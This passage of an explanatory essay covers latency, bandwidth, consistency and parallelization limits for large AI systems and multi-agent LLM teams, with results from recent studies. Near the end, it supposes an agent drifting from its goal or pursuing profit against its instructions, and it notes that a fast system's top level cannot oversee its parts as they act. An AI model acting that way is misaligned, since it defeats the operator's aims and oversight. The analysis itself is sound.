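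Sandberg sketched three enormous computers to explore the extremes. Zeus is a sphere of nearly solid diamond with a radius of 9,000 km. Its processing nodes are 0.3 mm wide and switch in about a trillionth of a second, so each could complete some 40 billion steps while a message arrived from a distant part of the sphere. Uranos is a swarm of machines around a star, as far out as the Earth is from the Sun. Its average internal delay is 660 seconds, long enough for a processor to complete about 7 × 10<sup>14</sup> steps. Chronos is a 100 km ball of quark matter whose parts switch as fast as nuclear reactions. It is by far the smallest of the three, but its parts could complete the most steps during a delay, about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup>.

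Connections also take up space. In Zeus, only about 1% of each node's links go to remote parts of the sphere, but these links fill about 2,200 times the volume of the nodes. The nodes form a layer 1,350 m thick around an interior full of cables.

Slowing such a machine shortens its delays relative to its steps, but slower parts also give off less heat, so the machine can be built larger. Sandberg's blog post describes a sphere that cools only by radiating heat from its surface. At full speed, its radius could be 470 m. At 3% of full speed, it would produce a thousandth of the heat per cubic metre and could grow to a radius of 470 km. Each region whose parts can stay in step would be only about 32 times wider, so the machine would contain about 32,000 times as many of these regions.

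### Physical limits on working as one

*Ultimate physical limits to computation* (Lloyd, 2000) calculates that a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre could perform about 5 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations per second on 10<sup>31</sup> bits if it used all its energy for computing. Each bit could flip about 10<sup>19</sup> times per second, or roughly 10<sup>10</sup> times in the time light takes to cross the machine. So even a computer this small would have to work as a vast number of nearly separate parts.

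Dividing the energy among more components doesn't change the total number of operations, because each component then runs proportionally slower. A builder who needs a single chain of reasoning should instead make the machine smaller. In Lloyd's calculation, the conflict between size and speed disappears only when the kilogram is compressed into a black hole. A signal could then get around it in less time than an average bit takes to flip, but the memory would shrink to about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits. Nobody knows whether a black hole can compute, and even Lloyd's uncompressed version resembles a thermonuclear explosion. His results are useful mainly because they show that better components make the problem worse, since faster parts complete more steps during the same delay.

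Markov considers most fundamental limits too loose to matter in practice, but makes an exception for one that Fisher published in 1988. Even with unlimited processors packed into three-dimensional space, only those within a distance proportional to t can affect an answer produced in t steps, because signals take time to travel. There are about t<sup>3</sup> of these processors, and each performs at most t steps, so a single processor could simulate them all in about t<sup>4</sup> steps. If the best possible method on one processor takes T steps, the parallel machine therefore needs at least about T<sup>1/4</sup> steps.

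For a job of 10<sup>12</sup> steps, this means at least 1,000 steps, leaving aside constant factors. On a flat chip the minimum is T<sup>1/3</sup>, or 10,000 steps. Adding processors can't reduce either minimum, because the extra processors would be too far away for their results to arrive in time. Many jobs will take much longer than the minimum because some of their steps have to wait for earlier results.

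### Delay and specialisation in brains

Brains face the same problem with much slower signals. The two halves of the human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a thick bundle of nerve fibres. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), Ringo and colleagues estimated that an average-sized insulated fibre between the temporal lobes takes more than 25 milliseconds to carry a signal one way. They conjectured that because of this delay, the brain does its most detailed and time-critical work within one hemisphere, and that the hemispheres became specialised as a result. Speech is a plausible example, because the sounds "b" and "p" differ by a few tens of milliseconds in when the voice starts, and a round trip between the hemispheres would take at least 50 milliseconds.

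Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but doubling the diameter of an insulated fibre only about doubles its speed while quadrupling its cross-section. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* reports that most fibres in the corpus callosum are about as thick in large species as in small ones, and that large brains add only a few thick fibres. A study of mice, *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness*, notes that the thick fibres do not fully make up for the longer distances. Chip designers face a similar choice. Markov explains that metal wires can be fast or densely packed but not both, so chips use thin wires for most connections and thick ones for long distances.

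Some evidence from living people supports the conjecture. In *The hypothesis of neuronal interconnectivity as a function of brain size*, Hänggi, Jäncke and colleagues found that larger human brains favour connections within hemispheres over connections between them, in both women and men. They regard this as confirmation, but long fibres also use space and energy, so larger brains might have the same pattern even if delay didn't matter.

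Comparisons between species are less clear. *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* cites meta-analyses in which rats, mice, cats and dogs showed no overall preference for the left or right paw, whereas about 90% of people are right-handed. But marmosets have smaller brains than cats and most of them favour one hand, so brain size is evidently not the only cause of handedness. Handedness is also only one kind of asymmetry.

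### How a slow whole can act quickly

People can react to things much faster than the whole brain can consider them. Sandberg attributes this to the brain's modules. Low-level modules handle most perception and movement by themselves, and slower high-level ones step in when necessary. He suggests that a much larger mind could have more such levels, each slower than the one below, and might still act as a unit at the top level.

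A large organisation can respond faster locally than it can as a whole. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a large chain of shops. An employee can respond as quickly as anyone else, but the company contributes only what it prepared in advance, such as procedures and having somebody at the door. Head office may have spent months on these. Similarly, a planet-sized system of specialists could respond locally within a microsecond but take minutes to change its overall plan.

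In his blog post, Sandberg calculates that an Earth-sized system could complete at most about 25 steps per second if every step had to involve the whole system. He adds that a large civilisation of very fast minds might find the outside world moving at a convenient speed, even if each of its members found the world frozen. But the top level could not supervise most of what the lower levels did as it happened. At 1,000 times human speed, a local group could do the equivalent of more than three minutes of human thinking before an objection to its first message arrived from the other side of the Earth.

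### Latency and bandwidth

Latency is the time between sending a signal and its arrival, and bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. For a message of M bits over a distance d, the total time is roughly

$$\frac{d}{v} + \frac{M}{B}$$

where v is the signal speed and B the bandwidth. Suppose an operator wants to copy a specialist with a trillion two-byte parameters over 4,000 km. At 400 billion bits per second, the copy takes 40 seconds, to which latency adds only 0.02. Ten times as many cables would reduce the 40 seconds to 4. But if the specialist sends a one-word warning, it takes 20 milliseconds however many cables there are. Sandberg cites an old saying among network engineers that money can cure bandwidth problems but not latency, because the speed of light is fixed.

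A system can often hide latency by requesting information before it needs it. If it sends 200 questions across the continent one at a time, it waits 8 seconds for the answers, compared with little more than 40 milliseconds if it sends them all together. It can't do this when each question depends on the previous answer, as might happen when a chemist and a toxicologist revise a molecule together.

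Another option is to store a copy of the data at every site. This works well for the periodic table, which hardly ever changes. But if the data change often, the copies can disagree.

### The price of consistent copies

Suppose a laboratory has one vial of a compound left, and two instances 4,000 km apart can each assign it to an experiment. Each instance marks the vial as taken in its own copy of the inventory, sends the other a message claiming it, and checks whether the other has already claimed it. If both finish within 20 milliseconds, before either message arrives, both conclude that the vial is theirs.

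Greater intelligence doesn't solve this problem. If the two copies behaved like a single inventory, one claim would have come first and the other instance would have seen it. To guarantee this, the time to write an entry plus the time to read one must be at least the one-way delay. Systems commonly handle this by making one site the leader and sending every change there. An instance at the leader's site can then act immediately, but an instance at the other site waits 40 milliseconds for approval, which is equivalent to 40 seconds for a human if the instance thinks 1,000 times faster.

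Many databases use a majority instead. With five copies, a change is complete once three have stored it, and a reader consults three. Any two groups of three share at least one copy, so the reader always finds the latest completed change. The system keeps working if any two copies fail. If three of the copies are in the same city, a change may take only a millisecond, but a power cut there would stop the system. Putting the copies on five continents protects against that but can raise the wait to 100 milliseconds or more.

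Markov's list of limits includes a related result, the CAP theorem. If the connection between two sites fails, each site has to refuse some requests or risk giving answers that conflict with the other's. A large collection of specialists would therefore need a rule for what each part may do when it is cut off.

Instances don't need to wait for each other when handling some kinds of data. If two instances add findings to a shared list, the order usually doesn't matter, so the system can merge their additions later. Operators can also divide resources in advance. With ten vials, each of two sites could control five and assign them without asking the other, although one site might run out while the other had vials to spare.

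Teams of language models already have these problems on a small scale. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave teams of up to five agents programming projects with 20 subtasks each. When the agents chose their own subtasks, they had conflicts over shared work and spent effort communicating, much as computers in a distributed system do. Mieczkowski and colleagues note that a central coordinator can reduce conflicts by letting only one agent change a shared resource at a time, but one slow agent can then delay all the others.

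These conflicts can occur even between agents in the same building. An agent that reads a file, spends five minutes rewriting it and then saves it is working from information up to five minutes old. For today's agents, this delay is usually much longer than the time a signal takes to travel. Faster thinking would shorten the agents' delay, and signal delay would then matter more.

### Training and running models across distant sites

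In standard training on many machines, each machine processes different examples, and they average their proposed corrections after every step. This works even between buildings if there is enough bandwidth. In 2023, Google trained its Gemini Ultra model across several data centres that synchronised at every step over the company's own network.

Sites linked by ordinary internet connections have to communicate less often. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, gives each site a copy of the model and lets it train alone for hundreds of steps. The sites then average their changes and all start again from the same updated parameters. For example, if a parameter starts at 1.0 and two sites move it to 1.2 and 1.4, simple averaging sets it to 1.3. DiLoCo also carries over part of the previous change, which speeds up learning. In the original experiments, eight groups of machines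 that synchronised every 500 steps matched the quality of standard training while communicating 500 times less. Those models had at most 400 million parameters.

In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, using machines on three continents. The machines trained for about 38 minutes, or 100 steps, and then typically spent almost eight minutes exchanging their changes, so they were computing 83% of the time. If they had exchanged changes after every step, and each exchange had taken just as long, they would have been computing less than 5% of the time. When all the machines were in the United States, an exchange took under two minutes and they computed 96% of the time.

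A signal can travel around the world in a fraction of a second, so nearly all of those eight minutes went to moving data. The main obstacle to training across distant sites is therefore bandwidth, which money can buy. The run was small compared with those of leading models, and no identical model was trained in a single data centre, so it is unclear whether the separation reduced quality. The longer sites train separately, the more their parameters diverge, and averaging two good sets of parameters can produce a set worse than either.

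Latency matters much more when a model is writing. The 100-layer example model from the previous section writes 390 tokens per second in one data centre. If two sites 4,000 km apart shared the work within every layer, the model's 200 synchronizations would take at least 4 seconds per token. If the first 50 layers ran at one site and the other 50 at the second, each token would require only one trip each way. The model would then write about 23 tokens per second, which is still faster than people read.

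While one token is travelling, the sites can work on tokens for other users, so the split need not reduce the total output of a system with many instances. But each line of thought becomes about 17 times slower. In 2022, a system called Petals divided a model with 176 billion parameters in this way among computers connected over the internet, and generated about one token per second.

If each site has room for the whole model, it is better to run complete instances there and have them exchange text. A page of conclusions takes only a few kilobytes, and no instance has to wait for a distant chip while computing a token.

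### Which tasks need close contact

Distance matters less the longer a part can work before it needs a reply. If it works for w seconds and then waits r seconds for the reply, it is active for w/(w + r) of the time.

If two specialists on opposite sides of a continent both think 1,000 times faster than humans and need a reply after every sentence of a proof they are writing together, each might think for 10 milliseconds and wait 40, so they spend only 20% of the time thinking. If they confer only after every eight hours' worth of human thought, they work for about 29 seconds between replies and spend more than 99.8% of the time thinking. At a million times human speed, the same amount of thought takes 29 milliseconds, and they spend about 42% of the time thinking.

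Parts of a system need to communicate quickly when they compute the layers of a network, work through a difficult proof or update a shared inventory. Controlling fast machinery also requires short delays, because outside events set the deadline. If a robot has to react within 10 milliseconds, its controller can be at most 1,000 km away by fibre, even if computing the response takes no time. Distant sites can screen thousands of molecules, search old literature and try different approaches to a problem, because each site can do a lot of work before the others need its results. Long separation still has drawbacks, since the parts learn different things and might even come to pursue different aims.

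Much of drug development falls in between. A chemist instance in Europe can design molecules for a long time without help from a toxicologist instance in Australia. But if the toxicologist discovers that a family of compounds is poisonous, the chemist should hear about it before the next scheduled exchange. An immediate warning would arrive in about 0.1 seconds, so at 1,000 times human speed the chemist would waste less than two minutes of thought. If the toxicologist waited until the end of the working day, the chemist could waste up to eight hours of thought.

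## What is gained by dividing work among many agents

A system that can't make one line of thought much faster can still finish a project sooner by running many at once. The time saved depends on how much of the work the agents can do at the same time and how long it takes to organise them. In experiments, some teams of language models beat a single agent by a wide margin, while others were slower or got worse results.

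### The steps of divided work

Suppose an operator wants to know whether a new drug might damage the liver, and the evidence is spread over 1,000 research papers. Someone first has to split the reading, for example into 20 batches of 50 papers with the same list of questions for each, and assign every batch to exactly one agent. The agents may need to exchange findings while they read. If two papers describe the same patients under different titles, those patients will be counted twice unless the agents reading them compare notes. Another agent might check the results by rereading a sample of the papers, and one agent has to combine the 20 sets of notes into a single estimate.

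A single agent wouldn't need to assign anything, and it could spot the duplicate patients if both papers were in its context. Dividing the work therefore creates new work. It can also lose information, because agents have to compress what they know into messages, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. For example, an agent that reports "no liver damage in this batch" may leave out a slightly raised blood value that would have mattered next to a similar value in another batch.

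### Amdahl's law

The parallelizable fraction, p, is the share of a task's work that different workers can do at the same time. Amdahl's law gives the largest possible speed-up, S, for N workers:

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/N}$$

The undivided part, 1 − p, takes as long as it did before, and the workers share the rest equally. Suppose one agent would need 100 hours for the liver review, 95 for reading and 5 for writing the questions and the conclusion. Twenty agents could finish in 9.75 hours, about ten times faster. A hundred agents would need almost 6 hours. Even a million would need slightly more than 5 hours, so the speed-up can never exceed 20.

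If agents can share only half of the work, the maximum speed-up is 2. Nine agents achieve a speed-up of 1.8, which is 90% of that maximum. The liver review needs 171 agents to reach 90% of its own maximum.

Amdahl's law applies to a job of fixed size. People with more workers often take on a larger job, and Gustafson's law covers this case. In the same 100 hours, 1,000 agents could read a million papers, which would take one agent about 95,000 hours. That is a speed-up of about 950, provided that writing the questions and drawing a conclusion still takes only 5 hours with a thousand times as much evidence. A large collection of specialists can therefore do far more than one agent in a given time, even when it can't finish a particular job more than 20 times faster.

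### The cost of coordination

Amdahl's law assumes that workers never get in each other's way. Neil Gunther's universal scalability law adds a cost for coordination:

$$S = \frac{N}{1 + \alpha(N-1) + \beta N(N-1)}$$

Here α measures contention, the time workers lose waiting for something only one of them can use at a time, such as a shared file. β measures coordination, the time workers spend keeping each other informed of their progress. It multiplies N(N − 1) because every worker may need to update every other. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If β is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with α in place of 1 − p.

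With α = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the liver review takes

$$5 + \frac{95}{N} + 0.1\,(N-1)$$

hours. Each additional agent shortens the reading but adds six minutes of coordination. The 31st agent saves slightly more than six minutes and the 32nd slightly less, so the review goes fastest with 31 agents. In general, the peak is at

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\beta}}$$

which is 30.8 in this case. The review then takes about 11 hours, nine times faster than with one agent.

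| Agents | Amdahl, p = 0.5 | Amdahl, p = 0.95 | Universal scalability law, α = 0.05, β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 1.9 | 12.4 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 19.6 | 0.95 |

If a thousand agents all talked to each other, they would take longer than one agent, because they would spend nearly all their time on updates. No sensible operator would set them up this way. If every agent reports to one coordinator instead, the number of channels grows in proportion to the number of agents, but the coordinator can become a bottleneck.

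### The critical path

The fraction p is hard to know in advance for a real project, so planners often look instead for the critical path, the longest chain of steps in which each must wait for the one before. A project can't finish before its critical path does, however many workers it has.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI used a measure of this kind to train Kimi K2.5, a model from early 2026 that learned to divide tasks among helper agents. The measure goes through a task stage by stage and counts

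$$C = \sum_t \left( m_t + \max_i s_{i,t} \right)$$

where m is the number of steps the main agent takes in stage t, and s is the number that helper i takes. Only the slowest helper in each stage counts, because the main agent has to wait for it.

Suppose the main agent takes 2 steps to hand out the work, three helpers take 10, 12 and 30 steps, and the main agent takes 3 more to combine the results. The group takes 57 steps in total, but its critical path is only 35 steps. If the main agent gives half of the 30-step job to a fourth helper, the path shrinks to 20. If it splits the 10-step job instead, the path stays at 35.

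The measure used in training affects how a model learns to divide work. If training penalised the total number of steps, the model would have little reason to use helpers, since dividing work usually adds steps. A reward for using many helpers would encourage it to start useless ones. Counting only the critical path, the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence, favours a new helper only if it shortens that chain. However, a step can take anything from a second to several hours, so a path with fewer steps isn't always faster.

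### How close real teams come to Amdahl's limit

Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether Amdahl's law holds for language models by varying how much of each programming project the agents could do in parallel. In the most parallel version, 18 of the 20 subtasks were independent. In a mixed version, 10 formed a chain, and in the most serial version, 16 depended on one another. Amdahl's law limits five agents to speed-ups of about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.2 times for these three versions, respectively.

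Each team consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. As the law predicts, the teams gained most on the parallel projects and almost nothing on the serial ones. On the parallel projects, teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not fall significantly short of the limit, but teams of the other two models did.

Teams worked faster when the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance. Their median speed-up over all projects was 1.36, compared with 0.88 when the agents chose their own subtasks, so the typical self-organised team was slower than a single agent. Self-organised agents edited the same file at the same time, replaced files that a teammate had finished, and started subtasks before the code they depended on existed. The median number of failed tests was 19 for their teams and 4 for teams with assigned subtasks.

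Slow agents were more of a problem in teams with fixed assignments, where the median wait for the slowest member was 2.6 seconds per round, compared with 1.4 seconds in teams that could redistribute work. Both kinds of team also used a lot of computation for what they gained. On serial projects with assigned subtasks, teams used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as a single agent and finished only 1.13 times as fast.

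These projects were easier to divide than most real ones, because the researchers had already listed the subtasks and their dependencies. They were also short, so a few seconds of waiting or an exchange of messages mattered more than in a project lasting weeks.

### Tasks that teams improve and tasks they worsen

A team can also produce better or worse results than one agent, regardless of speed. Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. The strongest of the nine models were leading ones from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The regression they fitted to the results covers at most four agents. Each team had the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent, so each member had fewer.

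The largest gain was in financial analysis. Single agents scored 34.9% on average, while teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. Financial questions divide naturally, since one agent can read a company's filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations. The coordinator then combines what they find.

The largest loss was in a planning task based on the game Minecraft, where agents make objects from a limited stock of materials. Single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time, and the success rates of all four kinds of team were 39% to 70% lower in relative terms. To build a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the stock, although every agent could already see the stock and the lookup took only one step. The third agent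 did the only necessary work, and the messages used up rounds that the team could have spent on planning.

| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

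The team columns show the change relative to the single agent's score. The average change over all tasks and designs was −0.3%, so a team was about as likely to hurt as to help unless the operator matched it to the task.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time, because there is less left to improve. Their results include exceptions in both directions. Some teams improved on a single agent that already scored 62.9% at office work, while teams with a coordinator did much worse than a single agent at command-line work, where the single agent scored only 34.4%. Whether a task divides into separate parts seems to matter more than how hard it is. Their formula explains only about 37% of the variation in scores on data it wasn't fitted to, but it predicted the best design for 87% of the combinations they had held back,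 so it is more useful for choosing between designs than for predicting scores.

How teams checked their work also mattered. In the weakest design, agents worked alone and a final step combined their answers without comparing them. The researchers estimated that errors caused 17.2 times as much extra work in this design as in a single agent, and 4.4 times as much when a coordinator reviewed results. The effect on final answers was much smaller, with teams making roughly 1.1 to 1.3 times as many errors as single agents.

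### Why copies make the same errors

Checking works best if the checker doesn't share the errors of the agent it checks. Suppose five agents each answer a question correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 84% of the time, and with 31 agents it is right about 99% of the time. If all the agents make the same errors, the vote is right 70% of the time no matter how many agents vote.

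Copies of one model share its false beliefs. Each copy chooses its tokens partly at random, but this changes the answer mainly where the model is unsure. For example, a model might give the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The most common answer among 100 copies would then almost certainly be right, because the wrong answers are split six ways. But if the model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, about 95 of the 100 copies will agree on it.

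Statisticians measure this loss with a formula from Leslie Kish's work on surveys. If every pair of agents has a correlation of ρ, then N agents are worth only

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, 30 agents count as 7.7, and at 0.5 they count as 1.9. However many agents join, the number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 in the first example and 2 in the second.

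Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pulling together each contribute less as the group grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) applied this idea to teams of up to 30 agents in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The agents first answered alone, then revised their answers in two rounds. In debates, they saw the other agents' answers before revising. In a self-correction condition, each agent saw only its own previous answer.

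Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. According to the fitted curves, a debating team of any size would be worth at most about 1.2 independent agents on two sets of multiple-choice exam questions. On mathematical word problems the limit was about 1.8, but 30 agents that revised their own answers without seeing the others' were worth about 6. The debating teams were worth less because reading each other's answers had made their agents more alike.

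Debate didn't make the teams more accurate than self-correction either. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 10% for a single agent to between 26% and 28% with either method. Bertalanič and Fortuna also showed some agents answers to unrelated questions as a placebo. These agents kept about as much variety as the self-correcting ones. They conclude that the benefit usually credited to debate comes from giving the model another chance to think.

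The agreement was even stronger in the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. In Qwen3-8B, a small model that reasons at length, five debating copies gave about as much variety as one. Some of this agreement is harmless, because Qwen3-8B alone answered 87% of these questions correctly, and copies that all give the right answer don't need more variety. But the ceiling also appeared when the researchers looked only at which agents were right or wrong on each question, so the copies shared many errors.

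All the models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, except in a check with one of Google's smaller Gemini models. The tasks had short answers, and every agent had the same information. Leading models that run experiments and read different documents might differ more from one another.

### What real specialisation adds

Bertalanič and Fortuna also built teams from equal numbers of Qwen, Llama and Ministral agents, three models from different companies. This raised the limit on a debating team from 1.2 to 1.9 independent agents on one set of exam questions, from 1.2 to 1.8 on the other, and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. No other change they tested raised the limit in debates. However, a weaker model can add variety by making new mistakes, so variety alone doesn't make a team more accurate.

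The gain is clearer when agents check each other. Suppose two toxicologist agents screen the same compounds and each misses 10% of the dangerous ones. If the agents are copies that miss the same compounds, 10% still get through. If their errors are independent, only 1% do. Real models fall somewhere in between, because even different companies train their models on much of the same text. A laboratory test can help more than a third model would, because its errors don't depend on any model's training data.

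Further training on thousands of toxicity tests may teach an agent which chemical groups make compounds toxic, whereas a prompt that calls a generalist a toxicologist doesn't. Copies of the same model can also specialise through their contexts. If one has read all the animal studies and another all the patient records, they can contribute different facts, although their identical parameters may lead both to misread the same kind of table.

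In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it. He regards the similarity of today's AI instances as a severe limitation but expects it to shrink. Artificial networks are much easier to change than brains, so further training could eventually make a team of AIs more varied than a human team of the same size.

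### The best team size under a fixed budget

An operator who can afford 100 agents could put them all in one team, or have them work separately and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (November 2026) compared these options with a range of team sizes in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*. They used 12 tasks in which a program could score every attempt, such as speeding up code for graphics chips, writing a formal proof and attacking a web browser. Agents worked for 12 hours, and team members could post and read notes on a shared forum.

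With 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, ten separate teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. Their scores were 27% higher on average. On the four tasks where a single team of 100 was also tested, the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. Ten was the best team size on three of these tasks. On the fourth, two teams of 50 did best, and both reached the maximum score.

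The explanation involves both the average score of an attempt and the luck of having many attempts. If scores follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of n attempts has an expected score of

$$\mu + \sigma a_n$$

where a is about 1.5 for 10 attempts and 2.5 for 100. In one of the tasks, which involved classifying the points of a network, a single agent scored 52.1 on average with a standard deviation of 11.8. The best of 100 agents should therefore score about 82. A team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten teams should score about 92. Teamwork raised the average by much more than the operator lost by having fewer attempts. A team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it has to rely on its average.

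That average stopped rising as teams grew larger, and between 64 and 100 agents it fell on all four tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to copying. In one team, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good ideas quickly in a small team but can lead a large one to settle on a single approach too early. However, they ran each large size only one to five times, and part of the decline might come from the forum, whose index listed only new and unread posts in the largest teams.

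The bell curve fits some tasks poorly, and it correctly predicted the winning method on only 9 of the 12. When the researchers repeated the comparison on eight tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, teams gained less where a single agent already did well and clearly more on hard tasks. The approach also depends on a reliable score. Without one, someone would have to work out which of the ten teams had the best answer.

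The Meta study *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much of a team's advantage can come from sharing. The researchers gave up to eight AI research workers 72 hours to build prediction programs for 30 past competitions, and compared the results with those of the human entrants. Each worker had its own chip and could start from any solution in a shared database.

| Workers | Average percentile after 24 hours | Average percentile after 72 hours |
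|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4, with sharing | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8, with sharing | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, without sharing | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Eight workers that didn't share started faster than one worker but levelled off near the result it eventually reached, while eight that shared went well beyond it. Four workers did about as well as eight, so most of the gain came from the first few. According to the formula that Hambardzumyan and colleagues fitted to their results, doubling either the workers from eight to 16 or the time from 24 hours to 48 would add only about three points. The formula assumes that more workers always help, so it can't be used to find a point at which they start to hurt.

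Another study, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026), had groups of 1 to 32 agents develop web applications. It found a best size of about eight agents, where the number of tokens per agent was usually lowest, but this measure indicates little about the quality or speed of the work. Total token use kept rising with group size, so larger groups still cost more.

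The evidence on managers is mixed. Assigning subtasks helped in experiments by Mieczkowski and colleagues, and a coordinator gave the best results in financial analysis. But when Wang and colleagues had one agent assign the work, the teams did worse than both teams without a manager and agents working separately on all three tasks they report. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average unmanaged team scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could learn about each other's findings only through it. Managers probably help most when the parts of a job are clear from the start, as in a list of programming subtasks. When nobody knows which approach will work, agents need to learn quickly what others have tried.

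### Whether research can absorb millions of agents

All these teams are tiny compared with the populations that writers on superintelligence imagine. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the trends of the past decade lasted another ten years, the computing power available to AI, counting gains from more efficient programs, would grow ten-billion-fold. That would be enough to run more instances than there are people on Earth for every instance that can run today.

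Trammell asks how much faster research would go with so many researchers. Two factories can make twice as many robots as one, but two research teams that make the same discovery add almost nothing to what one would have found. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Standard economic models leave out this requirement. They allow that doubling the number of researchers may less than double the speed of progress, but they assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast.

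Trammell thinks a robot factory couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes even if it hired every engineer in the world, because the engineers would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. With an accurate simulator of the production line, they could test many changes at once. He calls such tools "parallelization technology" and includes software that coordinates teams of agents. In his model, the scarcer of the two, researchers or parallelization technology, limits progress at any given time.

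Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 AI researchers and has the tools to use 100,000 productively. If the number of researchers grows tenfold each year and the capacity of the tools doubles, the laboratory will have a million researchers after two years but can use only 400,000 of them productively. From then on, useful research effort doubles each year instead of growing tenfold.

This matters most for AI research itself. If AI systems could do all of it, better programs would allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and these would write still better programs. Many writers expect this feedback to produce an intelligence explosion, in which progress becomes faster and faster. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

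| How fast parallelization technology improves | Result |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research effort grows | The explosion happens as the standard models predict |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but slower than research effort grows | The explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

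Trammell names two obstacles in AI research. Experiments such as training runs involve steps that must happen in order, so more chips allow more runs at the same time but don't necessarily make any single run faster. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and learn from each other's results. They can't try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters were a single bit, there would be 2<sup>10 trillion</sup> possible models, and light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross a device that could store them all.

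Trammell's argument shows that a forecast of an intelligence explosion needs an estimate of how fast parallelization improves, which he acknowledges hardly anyone has studied. He thinks a shortage of researchers has usually held back progress more than the difficulty of dividing their work has. He also expects automation to speed up research in other ways, because AI researchers could become more skilled as well as more numerous. So his argument doesn't show that an explosion is unlikely, or even that it would come late.

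He proposes giving increasingly large groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time and measuring how progress changes. The experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Hambardzumyan and colleagues are small versions of this, with at most 100 agents and eight workers respectively. In both, gains were steep at first but soon levelled off, but each experiment gave the agents only one well-defined problem at a time. A whole field has thousands of open problems, so a research organisation could keep assigning additional agents to different problems long after any single problem had enough. The limit would then depend more on how many problems couldn't be solved until others were.

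### How well identical agents coordinate

The main reply to worries about coordination, which Trammell makes himself, is that AI researchers should find coordinating much easier than people do. New instances can start with the context of existing ones and share their code and experimental records. He expects the change from human to AI researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively. But the jump would be finite, and a population that kept growing could eventually reach the new limit.

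The software engineer Frederick Brooks observed that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because the existing staff have to stop and train the newcomers. A copy of an agent that already knows the project can join without this training.

The advantage is smaller once the copies are at work. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested only teams made up of copies of one model, yet the copies overwrote each other's files. Copies still need messages, a common record or a rule about who does what to keep track of each other's work, much as people do. Being alike can even cause conflicts, because copies with the same information may all pick the same subtask. None of these experiments compared AI teams with human teams on the same project, so they don't show how large the advantage is.

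Better coordination also can't speed up the serial part of a job. In the liver review, suppose coordination takes a hundredth of the time, so that each additional agent adds less than four seconds instead of six minutes. The best team size rises from 31 to about 308, but the speed-up only roughly doubles, from 9 to 18, because one agent still needs five hours for the questions and the conclusion.

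## Whether the parts act on consistent aims

Good coordination can stop agents from overwriting each other's files, but it doesn't guarantee that they work towards the same outcome. Suppose a drug company asks an agent to choose the safest of five compounds. If the agent chooses a different compound each time it runs, its answers aren't repeatable. Or it might lose track of its goal during a run, starting out looking for the safest compound and choosing the cheapest 300 steps later. And if one instance looks for the safest compound while another looks for the most potent, each may pursue its own aim consistently, but the system they form has no single aim.

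Coherence is also separate from alignment. An agent that chose the most profitable compound on every run, whatever its instructions, would be very coherent and clearly misaligned.

### Bias and variance

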